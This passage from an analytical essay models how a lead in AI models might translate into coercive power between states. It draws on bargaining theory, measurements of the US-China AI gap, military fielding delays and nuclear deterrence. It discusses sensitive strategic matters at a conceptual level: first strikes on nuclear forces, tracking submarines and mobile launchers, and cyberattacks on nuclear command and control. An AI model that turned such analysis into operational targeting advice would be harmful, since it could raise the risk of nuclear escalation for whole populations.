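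In the two-period game based on Powell's 1991 article, the implied *k* rose with the cost of war until the threat disappeared. Here, a higher cost never hurts the weaker state and can help it. The results differ because the earlier game allowed only attack or peace, so the weaker state suffered the destruction of any war. With bargaining, it can make concessions to prevent the attack, and a leading state with higher war costs accepts smaller ones.

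Bargaining also restores the formula's reward for being ahead, because the leader receives whatever the trailing state concedes. A government that does not care about status and never expects to fight could therefore still want an AI lead for the concessions it would bring.

If the rival makes the demand, *k* is still *mV* once the threat is credible, but the state behind also loses a lump sum when the gap crosses the threshold. That sum is 15 if the costs are 10 for the rival and 5 for the state behind. Near the threshold, a tiny change in the gap can do more harm than a large change elsewhere, and no single coefficient describes this pattern well.

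### Leverage without a credible attack

The calculation assumes that everything the two states dispute is one stake, and that the leader can affect its division only by threatening war. But states also argue over airspace, fishing rights and the treatment of each other's allies, and stronger forces may help a state get its way in these disputes even when neither side would start a major war. For example, a coast guard with better surveillance and more ships can push a rival's boats away from a reef, and the rival may accept this because it would lose a small clash.

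Fearon's 2018 model covers this use of arms as well as deterrence and conquest. Both states would save money by competing less over the smaller disputes, and to some extent they can. But if they cut their forces too far, at least one would do better by attacking. This "war constraint" limits how far they can disarm.

Suppose force would cost the leader 50, so it cannot extract anything by threatening a major war over the stake of 100. The two states also have smaller disputes worth 20 in total, which they settle in proportion to each side's chance of winning a war. At even odds, each gets 10. If a lead raises one side's chance to 90%, that side gets 18 and its rival gets 2. The rival has lost 8 even though it faces no credible threat of attack.

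Below the threshold, Grieco's coefficient *k* is then 20*m* rather than zero. With *m* = 0.02, *k* is 0.4, compared with 2 from the threat of a major war once force is usable. A government in this position should still pay some attention to its rival's gains, but it should accept many agreements that it would reject if it feared an attack. The size of the effect in practice depends on how often strength settles such disputes. Fearon's model assumes that strength settles them, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

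Fearon's model also explains why deterrence is expensive for both sides. Arming costs money, so a state that arms to deter its rival gets less out of peace. War then becomes relatively more attractive to that state, and its rival has to arm more to deter it in turn. This mechanism does not require either state to be unsure of the other's aims. Many accounts of arms races rely instead on the security dilemma, in which a state that only wants to protect itself looks threatening to a rival that is unsure of its aims.

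A simplified example shows the first step of this loop. Two equally strong states each hold 50 and face a cost of war of 10, so war is worth 40 to each. Each must also spend on arms as long as the rivalry continues, but a victor could stop. If arms cost 4, peace is worth 46 and both prefer it, but if arms cost 12, peace is worth 38 and both would do better by fighting. An AI lead that forced both sides into much higher military spending could therefore make war more likely even if it left their odds of winning unchanged.

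### Answering a lead with arms

The state behind can spend some of its wealth on arms to counter the leader's better odds. Two political scientists used this option to argue that scholars had overstated the importance of relative gains.

Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argued that rivals should usually trade even if one profits more than the other. Trade leaves a state better off unless it must spend its whole gain on the military to protect itself. That happens only when the gains are divided very unequally or states put a large fraction of their gains into arms.

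In the treaty worth 3 to one state and 8 to its rival, suppose the rival spends a quarter of its gain, or 2, on arms, and the state has to match that spending to stay safe. The state still keeps 1 of its 3, so it should sign. If the rival spends half its gain, the state should refuse, because matching that would take 4. In general, if the rival spends a fraction *s* of its gain on arms, the state should sign as long as *sb* is smaller than *a*. When *s* is 5%, the state should sign if the rival gains less than twenty times as much as it does.

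Powell (1993) went further in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, only two years after publishing his model of relative gains. In the later model, two states repeatedly divide their resources between military power and the things they actually value, and decide whether to attack. Under some conditions, both can arm enough to keep the peace indefinitely. Powell concluded that the problem of absolute and relative gains is "superfluous". One reading is that a state always has to decide how much to spend on defence, and a rival's economic gain is one of the things that can change that decision, so we don't need a separate theory of why the state cares about it.

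In the threshold calculation, the option to arm limits what the state behind can lose. With *V* = 100, *c* = 10 and leader's odds of 90%, that state would concede 30 if it did not arm. A leader with odds of 60% or less gains nothing from force, so the state behind can avoid the concession by lowering the odds 30 percentage points, without bringing them back to even. If each point takes half a unit of military spending, arming costs 15, half the concession. If each point takes two units, arming costs 60, and the state should concede instead.

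Cheap arms thus reduce *k*, but not to zero. With *m* = 0.02, each unit of the gap gives the rival two percentage points. Removing them costs the state 1, so *k* above the threshold is 1 rather than 2. The state is still worse off when its rival gains more, but its loss comes from military spending rather than concessions. The state could also use the money to raise the leader's cost of force, *c*. An increase from 10 to 40 would end the threat just as effectively, even though the leader would still have a 90% chance of winning.

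These calculations assume that the leader does not respond with more arms, and that one unit of spending cancels another. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the offence-defence balance, or how much easier it is to attack than to defend. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) found that a greater offensive advantage makes states worse off in peace, because they must spend more of their resources on arms to deter an attack. If the state in the treaty example needed three units of arms to cancel each of its rival's, a rival that spent a quarter of its gain would force the state to spend 6, twice what it gained from the treaty. Morrow's argument would still hold if the rival spent only 5% of its gain, since the state would then need to spend 1.2, less than its own gain.

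### When arming fails against an AI lead

Morrow's reassurance that a state can always arm out of its gains applies to trade, which gives both sides something they can spend. It does not carry over to a state that stops developing frontier AI while its rival continues. That state benefits by avoiding a danger it thinks the technology poses, and it can't use that benefit to buy missiles or air defences. It has to pay for them from an economy that may be growing more slowly than its rival's. An agreement to exchange AI chips or research is closer to Morrow's case, because each side could use some of what it receives for defence.

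His argument also relies on rivals spending only a small fraction of their gains on the military. A country that earns more from selling cars must spend some of that money to get more tanks. This trade-off may be weaker for a general-purpose AI system, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software might also find them in a rival's air defence network. The owner still has to pay for the computers that run the model and the weapons it guides, and computing power used for one purpose is not available for the other. But it pays to develop the model only once. In the treaty example, if the rival's whole gain of 8 were useful in war at no extra cost, the other state could not match it with a gain of 3.

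The kind of defence the trailing state can buy matters, as well as how much it can spend. A state can respond to an AI lead without an equally good model, for example by building more launchers, dispersing its forces, laying protected communications cables, or disconnecting a power station's controls from the internet. If such measures work well enough, a government can halt frontier development and still defend itself. If the only effective defence against a frontier system is another frontier system, the government would have to abandon restraint and resume development in order to arm itself.

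A state may also be unable to buy the equipment it needs at any reasonable price. If it depends on foreign chips and the leader or its allies control the supply, extra military spending may mostly raise the price of the few chips it can get. The cost of lowering the leader's odds by each percentage point would then rise steeply, perhaps until conceding *T* was cheaper.

Even affordable defences may arrive too late. Suppose a lead would become usable in one year, but the state behind needs three years to build the forces to cancel it. That state would be exposed for two years, and the leader would have good reason to make its demands then. The state behind could shorten that period by starting before it knows how large the lead will be, but it might spend heavily against a threat that never appears. The leader faces delays too, because it has to turn a better model into working equipment and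 trained units before its odds in a war improve. If that takes as long as its rival's preparations, a lead measured in months may never let it credibly threaten to attack.

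## How much of a lead in AI models survives in fielded forces

Coercive power depends on the fielded lead, which is the lead that remains in deployed forces after accounting for each side's delay in putting new AI to use. The size of the fielded lead depends on the gap between the two sides' models and the difference between their delays. Several groups measure the gap in models, but there is much less public evidence on the delays.

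### How far ahead American models are

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. To measure the national gap on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long it has been since the best American model last scored no higher. The gap peaked at 14 months, the time a Chinese model took to pass OpenAI's GPT-4.

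Epoch has since compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison is a fair guide to the gap between the two countries in 2026.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in software engineering, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning and cyber. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, only on cyber tasks, and looked for older closed models that performed about as well.

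According to a summary by Fudan University, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index instead used votes on Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers, to compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. Business Today (2026) quotes its conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed".

| Measure | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: US and Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
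| Epoch AI: closed and open-weight models | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI: two Chinese models, cyber only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford's AI Index: votes on Arena | March 2026 | 2.7% |

The Stanford figure looks small partly because it is a percentage of a rating. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the two ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage gap between them means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would cut it from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any votes. On the usual conversion, the 39-point gap means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

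Voters also ask many questions that both models can answer well. On CAISI's tests, which include harder problems, Claude Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task were about three times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

Other percentages for the gap between US and Chinese models also need careful reading. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Gaps in test scores can narrow simply because the tests have become too easy. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96%, which leaves almost no room to measure how much better the stronger model is.

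The choice of tests accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. DeepSeek's published results implied its model was about two months behind, while CAISI found eight. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public. On one of those, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. On a well-known public science test, the scores were 96% and 90%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the unpublished ones are probably the better guide. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months.

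The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI's four-month figure counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model unless the older one is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag rises to six months. The average gap in scores over the same period was 8 points. That is about seven months of progress, based on Epoch's finding that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

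Most of these methods measure the age of the American model that a Chinese model matches, not how long China will need to match the newest one. On UK AISI's narrower cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like an American model from February. But in April two American models had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was still well below the best American models in July.

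Chinese models appear to have trailed by roughly four to eight months for most of 2026, and the gap may since have started to widen. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

These measures exclude unreleased models, and Epoch warns that the leading closed labs do not always release their best ones. The measures also don't count how many copies of a model each country can run. If two states have equally good models, the one with the computers to run sixteen times as many copies is stronger. The tests also contain little that resembles military work, such as picking out a submarine in sonar recordings. A drone may need a model small enough to run on board, and a lead in the largest models may not carry over to small ones.

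### How a lead shrinks

Chinese AI models have stayed around six months behind American ones even though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Epoch AI describes three main ways a lab with less computing power can keep up: improving its own algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, copying the leaders' innovations, or using the leaders' models to help train its own.

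Copying is easiest when the leaders publish their methods, which they now do less often. According to Fudan's summary of the Stanford index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. But secrecy doesn't fully prevent copying, because a rival learns a good deal just from seeing that an approach works. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released one of its own four months later.

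In distillation, a lab sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get such answers independently. But the copy learns mainly what the lab thought to ask about, and it may do worse on problems that take many difficult steps. The Decoder suggested this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on the hardest cyber tasks.

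How much distillation helps Chinese labs is uncertain. Heffernan relays an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that 16 times as much training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about half, to the observed six and a half months. But Chinese labs could also have closed part of the gap with better algorithms of their own. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close through "large-scale distillation attacks" and by exploiting loopholes in export controls. It has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, so its account needs independent support.

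Theft could close a gap faster than any of these methods. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files, so a spy who copied them would get the whole model at once. The spy's country would still need computers to run it, and would not gain the skills or computing power to build the next one. Theft therefore removes the lead at first, but the lead can open up again.

A state can also buy the chips and training data it lacks, and recruit people. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help, chiefly American chips. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that Chinese labs still buy specialized training data but finds little sign that they are winning back many researchers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

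Most of these methods help a follower catch up with the leader more than they help it move ahead, because a lab cannot copy an innovation that nobody has made yet. A Chinese lab that matched the best American models would have to rely more on its own ideas and computing power, so its progress might slow just when it was about to take the lead.

### What could make a lead grow

Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its abundant electricity cannot make up for it. If that is right, tighter controls on chips and distillation, both of which the Institute for Progress recommends, could widen the gap. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The 13-month estimate, which is roughly the lead that would remain if distillation stopped completely, gives some support to the bottom of that range. A 24-month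 lead would require a larger advantage in computing power or faster research.

A lead in AI could grow if each better model helps its owner build the next one sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. But Epoch describes progress in its index since September 2024 as linear, and one would expect it to accelerate if AI were already speeding up research a great deal. UK AISI also found that the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the lead will grow.

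If AI speeds up the leader's progress more than the rival's, measuring the lead in months could hide much of the change. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on Epoch's index and both sides gain 14 points a year, so the rival trails by about seven months. AI then doubles the leader's pace but not the rival's. A year later, the gap has grown from 8 points to 22, but the rival has fallen only from about seven months behind to a little over nine, because the leader now gains each point in half the time.

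### From a model lead to a fielded lead

A short lead in AI models can survive in fielded forces even though armed forces take years to absorb new technology, because the rival's forces are slow too. If one state leads by seven months, both navies need three years to put a new model to use, and both sides keep advancing at the same pace, the leader's navy will always have models seven months more advanced than the rival's. Slow adoption is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a short lead, though it is commonly given as one.

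What changes the result is a difference between the delays:

Fielded lead = model lead + (rival's fielding delay − leader's fielding delay)

Suppose the leader's models are seven months ahead of the rival's, but the leader takes 36 months to field a model and the rival takes 30. The fielded lead is 7 + (30 − 36) = 1 month. In January 2030, for example, the leader's forces use models its labs had in January 2027. The rival's forces use models its labs had in July 2027, which match those the leader's labs had in December 2026.

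If the rival's delay were 24 months, the fielded lead would be −5 months, and the state with the better labs would have the worse-equipped forces. Slow military adoption does not by itself erase a steady lead in models, but a rival that adopts faster can cancel it.

The calculation also shows that a government can learn little from measures of the model gap alone. If an analyst estimates the delays at 36 and 30 months, and each estimate could be off by about six months, the fielded lead could be anywhere from 13 months in the leader's favour to 11 months in the rival's. That range is much wider than the disagreement over whether Chinese models trail by four months or eight.

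Delays also vary within a military. A staff officer might use a new model for planning within weeks of getting permission, while a new class of submarine takes decades. A state could therefore have a long lead in one kind of operation and none in another. Cyber operations probably have some of the shortest delays because they depend heavily on software.

The formula assumes that both sides keep advancing. If the leader stops developing frontier AI, its forces can still adopt existing models. With a seven-month lead and a rival that takes 30 months to field a model, the rival's forces would match the leader's last model after 37 months and then pull ahead. A halt might therefore give the leader a few years to negotiate or build other defences before its forces fell behind. In an area where the rival could field a new model in a month, the leader would have only eight months.

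These periods could be longer in practice, because a state that halts also stops producing new models for its rival to copy. They could be shorter if the rival's own AI speeds up its research.

### What armed forces need besides a model

Military and defence writers tend to put more weight on adoption than on the model. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security figures, who often described adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and none of the interviewees was confident of predicting how AI would change security.

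The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, identifies four sources of national power in AI: data, computing power, talent and institutions. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), a chapter by RAND researchers, gives a similar list, with governance in place of institutions. A lead in models comes partly from talent and computing power, but it is much weaker evidence of strength in data and institutions. The training data of a model that excels at science exams may include no recordings of a rival's radar. Even if the model can analyse such recordings, a commander may have no authority to act on the results.

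Scharre also points out that in 1913, a decade after the first powered flight, armed forces were only beginning to adopt aeroplanes, mostly for reconnaissance. Nothing about that use suggested the bomber fleets of the Second World War. An air force with slightly better aircraft in 1913 would have gained little from them, because nobody yet knew what aircraft were best used for. Armed forces may be at a similar stage with AI. In his September 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre reported that people still remotely piloted most of the drones in Ukraine, so those drones depended on a communications link.

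The most direct recent study of what forces would have to change is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It examines how AI could affect four contests in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It advises the US military to look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mass, deception, mission command (telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how) and cyber resilience.

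Only part of that advice depends on having the best model. Mass requires factories that can produce weapons in large numbers. Mission command requires officers to trust their subordinates, and perhaps their machines, with decisions they now make themselves. According to the study, the US military might need to change important parts of how it traditionally operates. If it changes slowly, a rival with a somewhat worse model could get more out of AI.

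China has some advantages in turning AI into fielded forces. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, which could help it mass-produce drones and missiles. Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are trying to spread AI through manufacturing, research and government services rather than to be first to human-level AI. He added that the country's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence.

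Qian warns that foreign observers often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and a national plan to adopt AI is not evidence that any unit has done so. Robots that weld cars also do not show that an army will reorganize itself well. The delays used in the calculation above, 30 months for the rival and 36 for the leader, are assumptions, and either side could actually have the longer delay.

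### Whether AI would speed up its own adoption

Better AI may shorten these delays. Suppose the leader's 36-month delay consists of 12 months for design and software, 12 for testing and training, and 12 for building equipment. If AI makes the design and software work four times as fast, the delay falls to 27 months. Even if that work took no time, the delay would still be 24 months. AI might also help run simulated tests or plan a factory, but it can do less to speed up steel deliveries or help soldiers learn a new way of fighting faster.

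If the leader and the rival both cut nine months from their delays, the leader's fielded lead stays at one month. If only the leader does, its delay falls below the rival's 30 months and its fielded lead rises to 10 months. That advantage would last only until the rival had AI good enough to make the same cut, which might take less than a year at the present lag.

Much larger reductions in delay would favour the side with the better models. Suppose AI and easier software updates cut the delays from 36 and 30 months to 6 and 5. The rival still adopts faster by the same proportion, but this now saves it only one month instead of six, so the fielded lead rises from one month to six. This could happen without any great scientific advance. Fielding the first version takes years, but once a military has drones with suitable onboard computers, it may be able to replace the model they run in weeks.

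Science could also move faster than procurement. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. A decade would then bring a century's worth of advances, and the newest American missile submarines could face sensors their designers never planned for. The state that designed the sensors would still have to manufacture them and spread them across an ocean, while its rival could respond with decoys or different patrol routes. If AI sped up research but not production, a state would have many designs that it had not yet built for its forces.

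## Coercing a nuclear-armed rival

Even a large fielded lead may be of little use for coercing a state with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Better drones and cyberweapons can raise Δ, which is how much the lead improves the leader's odds, but *c*, the leader's losses from using force, stays high as long as the rival can destroy the leader's cities. No improvement in the odds can offset losses worth half the stake or more.

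James Fearon applied this reasoning to AI in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Fearon starts from Schelling's point that a state can destroy an enemy's cities with nuclear weapons without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. The far larger American arsenal has given Washington no noticeable ability to make North Korea stop building nuclear weapons.

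Nuclear-armed states can still coerce each other. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but American leverage is limited because Russia can raise the risk of escalation over anything it cares about enough. An AI lead might therefore win a concession over something the rival cares little about, such as a distant reef, but probably not over something it values highly, such as a province.

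To be able to use force over vital interests, the leading state would have to prevent most or all of its rival's nuclear retaliation. It could try to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, block the order to launch them, or shoot the missiles down.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Ballistic-missile submarines are usually the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and the submarines are very quiet compared with the ocean. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from many sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar used to search for wakes on the surface.

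Pimpale's AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also describes satellites that scan the sea with laser pulses and could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He expects satellites to provide only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines in between.

The more detailed studies cast doubt on whether new technologies will expose submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies most often expected to do so and found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve detection. He expected even this improvement to be gradual, and considered a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

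*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes why software can improve submarine detection only to a limited extent. A sonar system that accepts fainter signals also produces more false alarms. The distance at which passive sonar can detect submarines appears to be shrinking despite better processing, because submarines are getting quieter. They are already so quiet that they occasionally collide.

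Stefanick also argues that new sensors help the side hiding submarines more than the side looking for them. China and Russia keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, in waters they can defend with aircraft, mines and attack submarines. Sensors are easier to install and maintain there than across a distant ocean. American submarines instead hide in the open ocean, where they have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres. All three countries can also use decoys and jamming. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

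A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, is more pessimistic about submarines' chances of staying hidden, although it mentions decoy drones as a defence. This concern has some historical support. Between the 1960s and 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

An unexpected scientific advance could also make a rival's submarines easier to find. Pruet and colleagues give the example of superconducting sensors, which are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull but need very low temperatures. AI is starting to help researchers look for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

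Even with such a sensor, the leader would need to build large numbers of long-endurance drones and satellites. It would also need weapons close enough to strike every submarine at about the same time. According to Stefanick, the United States had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 at the end of the 2022 fiscal year.

Missing one submarine could be disastrous, since a single one could carry up to about 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If a rival has ten at sea and the leader has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the leader's chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%, assuming the outcomes are independent. At 99% per submarine, it is still only about 90%.

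China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks, which they can hide in tunnels or under netting. AI could search satellite images and intercepted signals for these launchers much faster than human analysts. MacDonald (2021) simulated such a search in his doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*. He found that a radar system able to track the launchers would need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. A rival could still defeat it with cheap countermeasures or ones it already had.

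The price could fall, because satellites have become much cheaper to build and launch. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare French imaging satellites from around 1990 with the current SkySat model. The French satellites weighed 1,800 kilograms and cost $200 million each, whereas a SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and shows much finer detail. The cost of launching a kilogram into low orbit has fallen from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500.

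Cheap satellites are still far from being able to track mobile launchers continuously. The 21 SkySats can photograph a given place about six times a day, or every four hours. A launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 240 kilometres between pictures. At the planned rate of 30 pictures a day, it could still travel 48 kilometres.

A delay of a few minutes between sighting a mobile launcher and striking it increases the number of warheads needed to destroy it. If a missile arrives ten minutes after the last sighting, a launcher moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If each warhead can destroy a launcher anywhere within 30 square kilometres, the leader needs ten or eleven to cover that circle. After only two minutes, the circle is about 13 square kilometres and one warhead is enough. AI could therefore greatly reduce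 the number of warheads needed by tracking the launcher while the missile is in flight, but nine convincing decoys for each launcher would multiply the number of targets by ten.

### Blocking the order to launch

A leading state that cannot destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons might try to stop the rival from ordering a retaliatory strike. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack on nuclear command and control was the most plausible way for AI to help. Such an attack might disable early warning or disrupt launch orders. This method needs less new hardware than the others, but Fearon points out that the disruption would probably be temporary. The leading state would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the rival's government before the rival recovered.

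Pimpale says that missiles launched from submarines on low trajectories could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but AI might find flaws that let an attacker confuse or delay it. A ten-minute delay could then be enough to hit silos and parked bombers, but not a submarine whose position the attacker did not know.

Many of the countermeasures are simple. A state can disconnect critical systems from outside networks, bury command posts hundreds of metres underground, and check orders against random codes printed on paper. It can also arrange for retaliation without an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union had a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed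 its leaders.

An attacker would find it very hard to know whether its cyberweapon would work. Testing it on the real network would risk discovery, and the rival could see the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would therefore have to rely on a simulation of a system that its rival keeps secret. Better AI could improve the simulation, but only with good information about the target.

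Some defences would make an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that frightened governments could adopt automatic systems like Perimeter or give more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons (*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Institute for Law and AI, 2025). Other defences don't have this drawback. Fetter and Sankaran note that warning and communications systems would be harder to disable if many small satellites in low orbit replaced the few large ones now used.

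### Missile defence and the last warhead

Missile defence has to stop any missiles that the first strike misses. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China take about 30 minutes to arrive, and in that time the defender must track them, tell warheads from decoys, and guide interceptors to the warheads. AI could help with each task, but the leader would have to train it partly on data about the rival's decoys, and the rival can hide or falsify that data.

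The rival can also launch more missiles, send them by unexpected routes, or deliver warheads without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of kilometres. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Missile defense would require enormous production. Winter-Levy mentioned a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not Russia's. Interceptors in orbit would be closer to missiles just after launch, but most would be out of position at any moment because they keep moving around the Earth. The leader would have to build and launch many more than it expected to use.

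A simple calculation shows how well all these measures would have to work together. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, roughly the size of France's arsenal. A first strike destroys 95%, leaving 15, and missile defences stop 90% of those. On average, 1.5 warheads arrive. Each of the 300 has a chance of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of reaching its target. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is:

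1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

To bring that below 1%, the leader must reduce each warhead's chance of arriving from one in 200 to about one in 30,000. It can do this by improving the first strike, the defences or both.

| What the leader improves | Warheads that survive the first strike | Survivors that pass the defences | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 10% | 78% |
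| Defences only | 5% | 0.067% | 1% |
| First strike only | 0.034% | 10% | 1% |
| Both, by the same factor | 0.41% | 0.82% | 1% |

If only the defences improve, they must stop all but about one in 1,500 of the warheads that reach them. If only the first strike improves, it must leave an average of no more than 0.1 of the 300 warheads intact. The rival can also build more warheads. At the original percentages, doubling its arsenal to 600 raises the chance that at least one arrives from 78% to 95%.

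The assumption of independence makes a large difference. Suppose instead that the first strike has a 95% chance of destroying everything and a 5% chance that a single mistake lets all 300 warheads survive. On average, 15 warheads still survive and 1.5 still arrive. The chance that any arrive falls to about 5%, but if any do, the leader can expect to be hit by about 30. Real failures would probably be linked to some degree, because warheads share submarines and interceptors share software.

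A leader might attack without getting the risk below 1%, depending on what it hopes to win and how much it values its cities. Suppose the stake is worth 100 and the leader is certain to win the war, so the lead adds 50 to its expected winnings. If each warhead that arrives does 40 in damage, an average of 1.5 arrivals does 60, and the attack is not worthwhile. An average of 0.75 arrivals does only 30, which makes force usable if there are no other losses. But if each arrival destroys a city the leader values at 1,000, the average must fall below 0.05.

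### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that mutual deterrence has lasted because escaping it costs too much. His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's cost stays the same, the defender gains the advantage. The state leading in AI could then outbuild its rival in interceptors and surveillance satellites.

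To show that such savings are possible, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. Much of this is office work that AI might do. He also thinks components could become much cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

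These figures do not support an advantage as large as the one in his example, which cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. Pimpale predicts that AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even a tenfold reduction is more than the companies' accounts imply. If AI eliminated all spending on research, administration and sales, 31% to 51% of the companies' costs would remain. To reach a tenfold saving, AI would also have to remove between two thirds and four fifths of what remained, which includes materials, welding and assembly.

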